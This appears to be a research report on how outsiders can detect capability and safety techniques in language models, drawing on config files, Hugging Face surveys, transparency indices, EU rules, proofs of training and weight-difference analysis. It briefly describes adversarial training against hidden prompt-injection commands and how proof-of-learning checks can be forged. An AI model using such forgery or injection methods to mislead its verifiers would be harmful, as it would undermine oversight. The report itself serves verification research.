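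Developers can also build a watermark into the weights, for instance by training in an unusual behaviour or adding a pattern of noise to the parameters. Casper and colleagues describe such watermarks as harder to tamper with than those that depend on the generation code. Watermarks in the weights are also less visible, because they need no declaration. The same trade-off between durability and visibility applies to guard models and safety text. Because these are separate from the weights, they are easy to see and easy to switch off.

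| | Declared in files or code | Undeclared |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Attention variant, position encoding, number of experts, tokenizer | Optimizer, learning-rate schedule, data mixture, distillation, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
| Safety | Published guard model, safety text in a chat template, watermark settings in generation code | Refusal training, adversarial training, data filtering, watermarks built into weights |

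If visibility depended on whether a technique served capability or safety, the top-right and bottom-left cells would be empty.

### How many capability advances are architectural

The table doesn't show how common each kind of technique is. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) allows an estimate for capability techniques. It catalogs 36 pretraining innovations behind two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and sorts them into six categories. The last column below is a generous count of the innovations that could leave some trace in a release.

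| Category | Entries | Examples | Could leave a mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling training | 9 | Splitting a model across many chips | 0 |
| Architecture | 8 | Grouped-query attention, rotary encoding | 8 |
| Efficiencies | 7 | FlashAttention, 8-bit training | 3 |
| Training | 6 | AdamW (a variant of Adam), multi-token prediction | 5 |
| Data and tokenization | 4 | Removing duplicate lines, byte-pair encoding | 2 |
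| Scaling laws | 2 | Rules for balancing model size against data | 0 |

Architecture accounts for 8 of the 36 entries, or 22%. Another ten entries can leave traces in the files, but the quality of this evidence varies. The two tokenization methods are plain from the tokenizer files. Multi-token prediction, which has two entries, adds layers that a developer may or may not release. A method for spreading work evenly among experts leaves a small tensor. Two entries concern training a model to fill in the middle of a text, which usually adds marker tokens to the vocabulary. The evidence is weakest for the three entries on low-precision arithmetic, since a file that declares 8-bit weights doesn't show that the developer trained in 8 bits. Even counting all ten, half of the catalogue leaves nothing that an outsider could read from a release.

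Architecture's share depends on which methods the catalogue includes. Thirteen entries, including FlashAttention and every method in the scaling category, produce mathematically equivalent results more efficiently. Without them, architecture would account for 8 of 23 entries, or 35%. But Barnett deliberately left out post-training, which he says has also brought substantial progress. Adding instruction tuning, learning from preferences and reinforcement learning for reasoning would lower architecture's share, because none of them requires a new architecture.

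The catalogue also gives every entry equal weight, so the transformer, the basic design of nearly all current language models, counts as much as a method for removing duplicate lines. It relies on what developers cite, so it lists RMSNorm, a way of rescaling values between layers, only under Llama 3, although DeepSeek-V3 uses it too. Kimi K2's configuration file, which specifies DeepSeek-V3's model class, has a field for RMSNorm, so in this case the files are more complete than the papers.

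### Why a comparison can still be skewed

Safety work seems to depend on training even more heavily. Casper and colleagues sort safeguards for open-weight models into five categories: curating training data, training models to resist tampering, testing them against tampering, staging their release, and tracing where they come from. None of these concerns the structure of the network. The list leaves out guard models and other filters, which are among the most visible safety measures, because users can trivially disable them. It is also a research agenda, whereas Barnett's catalogue lists methods that developers have used. The two sources therefore suggest that the mix of techniques differs, but they are too limited to measure the difference precisely.

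A difference in the mix is enough to skew a comparison. Suppose a share p of a group's techniques leaves a declaration, and an observer detects a fraction a of the uses of declared techniques and a fraction b of the uses of undeclared ones. If developers use all the techniques equally often, the detection rate for the whole group is pa + (1 − p)b. The gap between capability and safety is then:

(p_capability − p_safety) × (a − b)

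This example assumes that 22% of capability techniques leave a declaration in the files, based on the catalogue's architectural entries, and that 5% of safety techniques do, a figure chosen for illustration. If an observer detects 95% of declared uses (a) and 40% of undeclared ones (b), they would detect 52% of capability uses and 43% of safety uses, even though undeclared techniques are equally hard to detect in both groups. If half of the capability techniques left a declaration, the gap would grow from 9 to 25 percentage points.

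The skew is larger still when a researcher compares grouped-query attention with refusal training, since p is then 1 for capability and 0 for safety. Muon would be a fairer match for refusal training, because an observer has to learn about both from developers or infer them from the weights. Qu and colleagues name Kimi K2, its successor K2.5, GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7 as models trained with Muon, and cite developers' reports for them. Such a list would miss developers who used Muon without reporting it, just as a list of safety adopters would miss those who used refusal training without reporting it. Even this comparison would be fair only if developers were as willing to report safety training as they are to report a better optimizer.

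## What surveys of open models find in files and reports

Surveys of many models give some idea of how willing developers are to report their training. Developers of language models almost always supply the information that software needs, but often leave out the licence, the training data and how they made the model. Their technical reports cover more than the files do but still have large gaps. None of these surveys covers closed models.

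### Required and optional fields on Hugging Face

Ajibode and colleagues started from a list of the models on Hugging Face in January 2025. They kept 317,133 language models whose configuration file they could download, and then looked for further information about each one:

| Information | Share of models with it | Where they looked |
|---|---|---|
| Model type (the architecture family) | 100% | Configuration file |
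| Library that loads the model | 98.3% | Hugging Face's own records |
| Starting model | 93.5% | Configuration file, README header |
| Reuse method | 47.3% | Keywords in the configuration file, tags and model name |
| Licence | 40.8% | Tags, README, configuration file |

The reuse method is how someone made the model from an earlier one, for example by fine-tuning it, merging it with another model, or quantizing it (storing each weight with fewer bits).

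Software can't load a model whose file lacks the model type, so the first user would notice the omission. A missing licence causes no error, though someone may ask about it later.

Software often fills in the entry for the starting model automatically, using that model's location on the developer's own computer. One file lists "/tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x", a temporary folder from which nobody else can identify the model. The new model loads anyway, so nobody has to correct the entry. After discarding entries like this, Ajibode and colleagues could confirm only 150,951 links between a model and the one it came from.

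They also report that 68 configuration fields persist across all models, including hidden_size and num_attention_heads. But they grouped the models by reuse method and counted a field as shared if at least one file in each of the seven groups had it, so a field could qualify by appearing in just seven files. One of their own examples, a chatbot based on GPT-2, has fields called n_embd and n_head instead of hidden_size and num_attention_heads. Only 13 fields appeared in at least half of the files in every group. A few of the 68, such as the dropout rates, matter mainly during training, but none concerns training data or refusals.

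### What the 97.7% accuracy measures

Ajibode and colleagues then built a classifier to fill in missing information. For each model, it takes the names of the fields in the configuration file, without their values, and the tags people attached to the repository, such as "4-bit" or "text-classification". They removed any word that exactly matched a possible answer so that the classifier couldn't copy it. They trained the classifier on 298,527 models and tested it on 16,579 others whose answers they already had. It was right about the model type for 97.7% of them, the library for 94.5%, the task for 91.3%, the reuse method for 83.2% and the licence for 74.2%.

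Every file in this sample already states the model type, so no classifier is needed to find it. The 97.7% result shows that the names of the other fields are enough to identify it, at least among 32 categories that group the rarer types together as "other". In an earlier round of testing, field names alone identified the model type correctly 96.9% of the time, and tags alone 46.5%. Tags were better than field names at identifying the reuse method, at 88.4% against 83.9%. A model's architecture is therefore easiest to learn from its file, while learning its history depends more on what people chose to write about it.

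The result for reuse methods is weaker than it looks. Fine-tuning accounts for 68% of the models with a known method, so a classifier could reach 68% accuracy by always predicting it. The labels used to check the predictions also come from keywords, not from independent knowledge of how the models were made. "Chat", "instruct", "sft" (supervised fine-tuning), "dpo" (direct preference optimization) and "rlhf" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) all count as fine-tuning, so even a perfect prediction would show only that someone had fine-tuned the model, not what they had trained it to do.

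Quantization and fine-tuning both happen after pretraining, but only quantization changes how software has to read the weights. In 99.1% of cases where a new version of a model gained the tag "gptq", the name of a quantization method, its configuration file also gained a field for the number of bits. For versions that gained the tag "sft", for supervised fine-tuning, the new field that Ajibode and colleagues list is rope_scaling, which appeared in only 24.3% of cases. That field concerns position encoding, not fine-tuning, and was probably added automatically when developers saved the model with a newer version of the library.

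Missing labels can also make some techniques look rarer than they are. Ajibode and colleagues used the classifier to guess the reuse method of the 167,089 models without one. This let them trace 131,788 chains of reuse, up from 31,795, with fine-tuning now the most common pattern. They conclude that developers substantially under-report fine-tuning. The exact share of each method is uncertain, because the classifier makes mistakes and unlabeled models may differ from the labeled ones it was trained on. But safety training is usually a form of fine-tuning, so under-reporting of fine-tuning would affect it too.

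### Why an older survey found a model type in only 43% of models

*Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (Taraghi, Dorcelus and colleagues, 2024) used data collected in June 2023 and found a valid model type for only 103,092 of 239,422 models, or 43%. The newer survey found 100%. The difference in samples is a better explanation for this gap than developers becoming much more careful between June 2023 and January 2025.

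Taraghi and colleagues included every kind of model on Hugging Face, and counted a type as valid only if it matched one of 175 names in the Transformers code. They rejected empty fields, but also fields that contained something else, such as the name of the person who uploaded the model. Ajibode and colleagues accepted whatever name the file gave, which produced 990 different types, and they had already dropped every model without a configuration file. The effect of dropping models is visible in their own figures:

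| Models counted | Number | Share known to have a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| All models on the January 2025 list | 1,048,575 | At least 30% |
| Models with a task label | 515,480 | 62% |
| Language models with a task label | 355,952 | 89% |
| Language models kept for the study | 317,133 | 100% |

The first share is a minimum because Ajibode and colleagues didn't check models without a task label. They found a usable configuration file for 89% of language models but for only 392 of 48,168 reinforcement-learning models, which often don't use the Transformers library. The models they dropped for lack of a file averaged 665 downloads, against 2,272 for those they kept. So files usually reveal the architecture of widely used language models, but not of every model on Hugging Face.

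Older surveys found bigger gaps in voluntary documentation. In June 2023, 52% of the models that Taraghi and colleagues examined had a model card. Hugging Face had introduced a tool and a guide for writing cards in 2022, but the share of new models with a card hardly rose afterwards. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) found information about the training data in only 15.6% of 52,227 language models. A survey of who filters training data for safety would therefore miss most developers if it relied on these repositories.

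Those 52,227 models came from only 299 base models, an average of about 175 each. In the newer survey, models kept an average of 98.2% of their parent model's configuration fields. A count of models that use some attention variant therefore mostly measures how often people reuse popular base models, and it far exceeds the number of developers who chose the variant themselves.

### Shared code in 164 architectures

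Developers also reuse each other's code. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) checked 164 language-model architectures in the Transformers library for code taken from other models. He looked at three core parts: attention, the feed-forward step that follows it, and the layer that combines them. At least two of these parts came from other models in 2 of the 15 architectures added in 2023, 39 of the 48 added in 2025, and 38 of the 43 added in 2026 up to 13 November. Meta's Llama is the most common source, with parts in 47 other architectures.

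Around 2024, the library's maintainers began to write new models as edits of existing ones, which makes reuse the normal way to add a model. Türkoğlu couldn't tell how much of the rise in these numbers comes from this change and how much from designs becoming more alike. Even a feature that anyone can read in the code can therefore appear to spread faster because people have changed how they write it down.

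The code is still good at showing exactly where two architectures differ. Qwen3's attention code differs from Llama's mainly by QK-Norm, which adds two lines and changes two others. But those four lines don't show how the released models also differ in data, training and size.

It is also often unclear whether a visible change makes a model better. Türkoğlu examined 40 technical reports and found 73 claims of a new architecture or training method. Only 19 came with a controlled comparison, in which the developers trained the model with and without the change and kept size and data the same. Another 34 had no comparison at all. He also cites other researchers' experiments, in which most proposed changes to the transformer brought no improvement when tested in a shared setup. A survey that treats every new attention variant as a capability technique will probably include some that don't improve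 capability.

### Safety measures in the reports of ten model families

Casper and colleagues looked for safety measures in technical reports and model cards. Among organisations that released a general-purpose language model in 2025, they took the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face and chose the most downloaded model of each. They treated model sizes that shared the same documentation, such as those of Qwen3, as one family. They recorded how much space each of five kinds of safeguard took up in the documents.

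The most common was data curation for safety, which six of the ten families mention:

| Space given to safety-related data curation | Model families |
|---|---|
| A dedicated section | Granite-3.3 (IBM) |
| A paragraph | gpt-oss (OpenAI), Nemotron-Nano (NVIDIA), Phi-4 (Microsoft) |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3 (Alibaba), Gemma 3 (Google) |
| No mention | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek), EXAONE-Deep (LG), LLaDA-8B (GSAI-ML), GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) |

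The documentation for the ten models doesn't mention releasing a model in stages, methods for tracing where a copy came from, or tamper-resistant training, which aims to keep a model safe even after someone else modifies its weights. Only gpt-oss has tampering evaluations, which test how dangerous a model could become after such changes, and OpenAI published a separate paper on them. The results were similar for the six image and video models in the table. The documentation for two of them mentions data curation for safety, and no model's documentation mentions any of the other four safeguards.

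These results provide little information about refusal training. Casper and colleagues left out ordinary safety fine-tuning to focus on safeguards that matter especially for open-weight models. A developer could describe thousands of refusal examples in detail and still get "no mention" for tamper-resistant training. A developer who used adversarial training could get the same rating, because adversarial training doesn't necessarily protect a model from later changes to its weights. The zero in this category therefore doesn't mean that no developers used adversarial training.

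The six mentions of data curation also cover more than filtering before pretraining. Casper and colleagues note that some of the paragraph-length descriptions are mainly about later safety fine-tuning. Training a model not to discuss dangerous material is different from keeping that material out of its pretraining data, so anyone who wanted to date the adoption of pretraining filters would have to go back to the reports and separate the two.

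A mention also doesn't prove that a developer removed anything. Qwen3 counts as one of the six, although the Qwen Team never explains how it used its safety labels. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit the amount of data filtered. They measured only the length of each description and warn readers not to treat their table as a scorecard.

### How to interpret "no mention"

Casper and colleagues also warn that "no mention" does not imply "no implementation". They offer three possible explanations for the gaps:

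- Developers rarely use these safeguards.
- Developers use them but don't write about them.
- Effective versions of the safeguards don't exist yet.

The second explanation is the problem for anyone measuring adoption, because the count would miss real adopters. If developers don't use a safeguard, either because they aren't interested or because it doesn't work well enough, a count of zero is correct.

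The most plausible reason for a missing mention may vary by safeguard. Casper and colleagues say developers commonly block known risky websites when assembling training data, although there is no standard way to do it. Some of the four families with no mention of data curation may well have filtered their data this way. But the paper describes existing methods for tamper-resistant training as unreliable and often harmful to a model's general abilities, which gives developers good reason not to use them. The count of zero for tamper-resistant training is therefore more likely to be close to actual use than the count for data curation, which leaves out those four families.

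Türkoğlu's sample gives some idea of how often reports omit things that developers must have done. He drew the 40 reports at random, balanced by year, from 64 that the Transformers documentation links to. Only 12 state how much computing power the developers used for training, and 29 give the number of training tokens. Every one of these models needed computing power and training data, so a report's silence about something does not show that the developers did without it.

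These figures can't be applied directly to safety training. Türkoğlu looked for specific amounts, and a report that gives no amount may still mention the chips the developers used. Developers may also have different reasons for leaving out a training budget and a safety method. Türkoğlu recorded nothing about safety, so we don't know from his figures how many of these 40 reports describe refusal training or the filtering of dangerous material.

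Training data is the hardest thing to learn about. Only two of the 40 reports describe the data mixture well enough for someone else to rebuild it, and only the report on OLMoE, an open model from 2024, also gives both the token count and the computing power. The figure of two is uncertain because Türkoğlu had two language models read each report and a third settle disagreements, and no person has checked their decisions. The first two models agreed poorly on the data mixture, with a kappa of 0.30 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The sample may also make reporting look better than it is, since 80 of the 171 architectures in the library's full list link to no preprint and so could not be sampled.

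Agreement on token counts was much better, with a kappa of 0.81. Only 3 of the 9 reports from 2020 to 2022 give a token count, compared with 11 of the 12 from 2025 and 2026. The earlier developers also trained their models on tokens, so the increase reflects a change in reporting habits. Dating the practice by its first appearance in each developer's reports would wrongly suggest that it spread gradually through the industry.

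## Developers' own accounts of training and attempts to verify them

Even when the developer of an open-weight model publishes a technical report with little detail, readers can find the attention variant in the configuration file. A closed model comes without that file, so outsiders learn how it was built mainly from what the developer chooses to publish. Some large developers write at length about safety training but disclose almost nothing about architecture, so outsiders can learn more about the safety training of these models than about their architecture, the reverse of the usual situation.

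### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report of March 2023 is the best-known early case. It describes GPT-4 as a Transformer-style model, pretrained to predict the next token and then fine-tuned with human feedback. OpenAI declined to give the model's size, further details of its architecture, the computing power used or the make-up of the dataset, citing competition and safety. It disclosed much more in the accompanying system card, a document about the model's risks and safeguards. The card describes how more than 50 outside experts probed the model, and how OpenAI used automatic graders during training to reward GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

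OpenAI's documents for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are similar. The Astra column below draws on OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) and the passages about data, training, refusals and robustness in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| | GPT-4 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | "Transformer-style" only | Nothing |
| Position encoding | Nothing | Nothing |
| Refusal training | Human feedback and automatic graders | Training to resist disguised requests, stricter refusals for users flagged as high-risk, separate rules for under-18s |
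| Data filtering | Removal of erotic text | Reduction of personal information |

OpenAI also describes adversarial training for Astra. An automated attacker called GPT-Red writes malicious instructions, such as commands hidden in a web page the model is asked to read, and OpenAI trains the model to ignore them. In OpenAI's own tests of hidden commands, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, making failures about 18 times rarer.

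Despite their length, these accounts are of limited use for dating a technique. The overview credits "new robustness safety training techniques" without naming any. OpenAI writes that Astra "continues to scale" the GPT-Red approach, which means that the company adopted it for an earlier model and that September 2026 is too late an adoption date. The section on data and training has one sentence on filtering, and OpenAI mentions alignment improvements in "the composition of our pre-training data" without explaining what it added or removed.

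Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 also opens with safety evaluations, conducted under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The commentator thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model is weaker at offensive hacking partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. Omitted training is even harder for outsiders to detect than refusal training, since there is no added step that could leave a trace.

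### Thirteen companies in the Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main model. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. Seven companies filled in their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored all the answers independently and agreed on 89.4% of them.

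Two groups of indicators are relevant to the reversal. The four "Model information" indicators cover a model's basic properties, its detailed architecture, the models it was derived from, and the time and computing power needed to run it. Under "Model mitigations", a company gets one point for each of five things: listing the safety measures it applied in post-training, matching them to risks, reporting how well they work, letting outsiders reproduce its tests of them, and describing how it protects the weights from theft.

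| Company and model | Weights | Total (of 100) | Model information (of 4) | Model mitigations (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open | 95 | 4 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Open | 66 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | 32 | 3 | 1 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | 31 | 3 | 0 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | Open | 26 | 3 | 0 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Closed | 72 | 3 | 2 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Closed | 46 | 1 | 4 |
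| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 41 | 0 | 2 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Closed | 39 | 0 | 3 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | 35 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Closed | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Midjourney, V7 | Closed | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Closed | 14 | 0 | 0 |

All five open-weight developers score a higher percentage on model information than on mitigations. Four large closed developers, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, score higher on mitigations. Among the other closed developers, Writer scores higher on model information, and Midjourney and xAI disclose nothing in either category.

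Wan and colleagues found that five companies describe their architecture in detail. The scores and the paper's counts for the other three indicators together show that these must be the five open-weight developers. None of the eight closed developers does so, not even Writer. OpenAI gets no points for o3, yet the configuration file of its open model gpt-oss-20b lists the attention type of every layer. Whether OpenAI reveals a model's architecture therefore seems to depend on how it releases the model.

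On average, closed developers disclose about as much about safety training as open developers. Closed developers earn 16 of 40 possible points for mitigations (40%) and open developers earn 8 of 25 (32%), but these scores include points for protecting weights from theft, which is unrelated to training. Without that indicator, the scores are 10 of 32 (about 31%) and 6 of 20 (30%). The reversal comes almost entirely from closed developers withholding architecture. They earn 4 of 32 points for model information, while open developers earn 16 of 20.

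Developers' accounts do not make data filtering more visible. OpenAI and Anthropic each score at most 3 of the 34 points for resources, a group that includes data processing. Eight of the 13 companies score nothing on the size, languages, subjects, accessibility or replicability of their training data. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure. A company that filters out dangerous biology might therefore stay vague about the filtering to avoid discussing the rest of the dataset.

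The scores are also hard to compare across years. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and Stanford University (2025) reports that Meta dropped from 60 to 31. But 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. A change in these scores can reflect stricter questions or less cooperation, so it does not show that a company stopped using any technique.

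### What a developer's statement proves

OpenAI had made its account of GPT-Red public by 3 September 2026. If the account is true, the company had adopted the training it describes by then. Readers have some reason to believe it, because employees could contradict a false account and customers or regulators could act on one. But the account also makes the product look better, and readers can't see how many attacks OpenAI used or how long the training lasted.

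Claims about an open model's architecture are more trustworthy than claims about its refusal training because anyone can load the weights and check the architecture. A false statement about safety training breaks nothing, unlike a wrong head count in the configuration file. Claims about a closed model's architecture lack this advantage. If OpenAI announced that Astra used grouped-query attention, nobody outside the company could compare the claim with the shapes of the model's tensors.

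Developers' accounts of their safety training need outside verification, which has so far been limited. Wan and colleagues report that only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well their mitigations work, and that no company released the code and prompts needed to repeat such tests. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. They conclude that outsiders cannot verify whether companies carry out their frameworks or whether the frameworks work.

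OpenAI took half the prompts in its tests of disguised requests from an attacker it had not used to generate training data, so a high score on those prompts can't come from memorising that attacker's tricks. It also worked with an outside company, Gray Swan, on tests of hidden instructions. Both steps make it more credible that Astra resists attacks, but a test of the finished model doesn't show which training produced the resistance. A developer can also publish wrong results by mistake, as OpenAI did with its scores for a set of health questions. It corrected them on 22 September because it had configured the test incorrectly.

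### EU documentation and who may see it

The European Union's AI Act makes developers write down much of what they leave out of public documents. Its Article 53 covers general-purpose models, which include nearly all large language models, and sets up three kinds of document with different readers:

| Document | Who may see it | Architecture | Training and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes | Training methods and data filtering, plus adversarial testing and alignment for the most powerful models |
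| Information for downstream providers | Companies that build the model into their own systems | Yes | Origin and curation of the data |
| Summary of training content | Everyone | No | Data sources and steps taken against illegal content |

Of the three, only the regulators' file has to cover refusal training, and authorities must keep it confidential. A company that builds a product on a closed model has a right to learn the model's architecture but not how the developer trained it to refuse. The public summary covers some data filtering, such as the removal of illegal content, but a developer that removed thousands of legal virology papers because they contained dangerous knowledge would not have to mention it there.

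Developers who publish the weights, the architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence don't have to produce the first two documents, unless their model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Outsiders therefore learn least from the Act about small open models, whose architecture they can already read.

These rules took effect in August 2025, and penalties became possible a year later. By the end of 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the index had fully signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply. Wan and colleagues expected the Act to improve disclosure about training data, but they point out that it requires little public transparency from developers. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a wider shift towards private disclosure in both legislation and voluntary commitments.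 If this shift continues, regulators could date the adoption of safety techniques much more accurately than academic researchers can.

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 Training Data Summary* (2026) is an example of the public document, dated 23 July 2026, the day the model entered the EU market. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an outside evaluation from the following month, gives the summary's general information section 71 out of 100 for transparency. Without the training data, an evaluator can judge whether such a summary is clear and complete but can't confirm that the listed sources are the ones Anthropic used.

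### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, with their versions and licences, so that users can find out whether they depend on a faulty one. An AI bill of materials would similarly list a model's parent, licence and datasets, and record how the developer modified the parent. Ajibode and colleagues want hosting sites to fill in parts of it automatically by scanning the files when someone uploads a model, because people often leave the entries blank.

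A scan of a model's files can't show what fine-tuning taught the model, so a developer would have to record refusal training by hand. The AI section of SPDX, a widely used format for bills of materials, has a free-text field for information about training. A digital signature on the document would show who filled it in and that nobody had changed it since, but not that the entry was true.

### How proof of training works

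A proof of training is meant to show that a particular training process produced a particular set of weights. Jia and colleagues set out an early version in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). A simplified procedure runs as follows:

1. Before training, the developer fixes the starting weights, the training program, its settings and the order of the data. It gives the verifier a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
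2. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and hands over a hash of each saved checkpoint.
3. The verifier then picks some intervals at random. The developer could not have known which ones when it handed over the hashes.
4. For each chosen interval, the developer supplies the checkpoint at the start and the data used. The verifier checks their hashes, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
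5. The verifier checks that the last checkpoint is the model the developer released.

Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals and the developer faked 50 of them. A verifier who repeats 60 random intervals has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one fake, using 6% of the run's compute. If only one interval is fake, the same check has a 6% chance of finding it. Post-training is a small part of most runs, so a verifier interested in refusals would need to sample it separately or repeat all of it.

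The comparison in step 4 is difficult because computers round numbers after each operation, and graphics chips may add them in a different order each time, so two runs of the same training can give slightly different results. A verifier can accept small differences, but a dishonest developer can use that tolerance to construct false checkpoints. Fang and colleagues showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) that forgers could exploit such weaknesses. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh instead had the developer train at higher precision and record how certain numbers were rounded, so that the verifier could follow the record and get exactly the same result. They demonstrated this on different types of graphics chip with models of up to about 117 million parameters.

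A verifier who repeats the steps has to see the weights and data, which a closed developer may refuse to show. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer instead turns each training step into a long list of equations and produces a short cryptographic proof that it knows numbers satisfying all of them. The verifier checks the proof against the hashes without seeing the numbers.

### Which properties a proof can cover

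A verifier can establish that the listed data and program produced the weights, and that a particular document was on the list. If the developer arranges the hashes in a tree, proving that one document is among a billion takes about 30 further hashes. If the list is sorted, the developer can also prove that a document is absent by showing the two adjacent entries it would fall between. But this rules out only exact copies, so the data could still contain a reworded version of a dangerous protocol.

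To prove that it had filtered its data, a developer would commit to a classifier and a threshold, then show that every document in the training set scored below the threshold. The proof would show only that the documents passed this filter, and it would be equally valid if the classifier missed half the dangerous papers.

Adversarial training is a bigger problem because the term has no agreed minimum. A developer could run a weak attacker for ten steps and still prove that it had trained the model on the attacks the attacker found. For the proof to be meaningful, the developer and verifier would have to agree on the attacker, the number of attacks and the level of resistance required. In OpenAI's case, the verifier would also have to check the work of GPT-Red, itself an AI system. Human ratings are also difficult, because a verifier can confirm that the developer used a given set of ratings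 but can't recompute what the raters thought.

### Cost and scale

Just storing the checkpoints for verification would take considerable space. The weights of Qwen3-8B take up 16.4 GB, so the weights for 1,000 checkpoints would take up 16.4 TB. The verifier also needs the optimizer's running averages to restart training from any checkpoint.

Zero-knowledge proofs require far more computation. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues proved the training of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Generating the proof took about 15 minutes for each training step on 16 images, while a verifier could check the finished proof in a fraction of a second. Qwen3-8B has roughly 800 times as many parameters. If proving time grew in proportion, one step on a similarly small batch would take more than eight days, and pretraining involves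 many thousands of steps on much larger batches. This is a crude extrapolation between different kinds of network, and better methods could reduce the time, but it suggests that current proofs are several orders of magnitude too slow for pretraining a model of this size.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a check in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that takes less computation than repeating the training. Models tend to be slightly better at predicting text they have just trained on than comparable text they have not seen, so a verifier can test each checkpoint on the data the developer claims to have used just before it. They tried this on language models, including one the size of GPT-2. The check provides only statistical evidence, and a small batch of refusal examples would be easier to fake than a large share of the pretraining data.

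Even a complete proof of training would cover only the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. If those safeguards lie outside the weights, as the word "configurations" suggests, both versions would have the same proof, and a customer would need separate evidence of which safeguards Anthropic was running.

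## Experiments that look for refusal and adversarial training in the weights

A proof of training needs the developer's cooperation, but anyone can examine published weights. Refusal training adds no label to the weights, but it must change some of them if the model declines requests that its base version would have answered. It is hard to find those changes and show that refusal training caused them.

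Researchers either subtract one set of weights from another or compare activations. The activations can come from two versions of a model, or from harmful and harmless prompts given to a single version.

| Comparison | What a researcher needs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before and after training | Both versions of the model | The directions in which training changed each layer |
| Activations of two versions on the same text | Both versions of the model | The average shift that training caused |
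| Activations on paired harmful and harmless prompts | One version, plus a clean reference to check whether someone has changed the pattern | How far apart the model keeps the two kinds of prompt |

### Subtracting one set of weights from another

If a weight matrix is W_base in a base model and W_post in the trained version, the difference ΔW = W_post − W_base is the full change training made to that matrix. The layer multiplies its input by the matrix, so for a given activation a, training changes the layer's output by ΔW·a.

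A matrix in an eight-billion-parameter model has millions of entries, and nobody could interpret them one by one. Singular value decomposition splits the difference into simpler parts, ordered from strongest to weakest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part multiplies an activation's component along v by σ and adds the result to the output along u. If σ₁ is 0.5 and an activation extends 4 units along v₁, the first part adds 2 units along u₁. If the activation is at right angles to v₁, the first part adds nothing.

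In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) took the 20 strongest directions from two matrices in every layer of the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the same million conversations through each model and collected the ten that scored highest and the ten that scored lowest on each direction. A language model then described in at most ten words what those conversations had in common. The word "refusal" appeared in 1.6% of the descriptions for OLMo, 5.4% for Qwen and 5.5% for Llama.

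The Allen Institute publishes OLMo's training data, so Zhong and Raghunathan could compare the directions with what the developers had used. They sampled 3,000 examples and had a language model sort them by topic:

| Topic | Share of supervised fine-tuning data | Share of preference data | Directions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1.13% | 0.47% | 16 |
| Translation | 5.57% | 7.30% | 37 |
| Marketing | 5.77% | 3.71% | 2 |
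| Politics | 3.74% | 1.74% | 0 |

Refusals left eight times as many directions as marketing, from about a fifth as much fine-tuning data. The number of directions therefore doesn't measure how much data the developers used, and a topic with no directions may still have been in the training set. The same amount of training might also leave more directions in one model than in another, so the percentages don't reliably show whether Llama's developers did more refusal training than OLMo's.

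### What happens without the base model

Subtraction requires the exact model that training started from, so outsiders can't do it for Qwen3-32B, which has no public base version. For the many derivatives on Hugging Face, outsiders must first identify the parent model, and Ajibode and colleagues could confirm a parent for fewer than half of the derivatives they studied.

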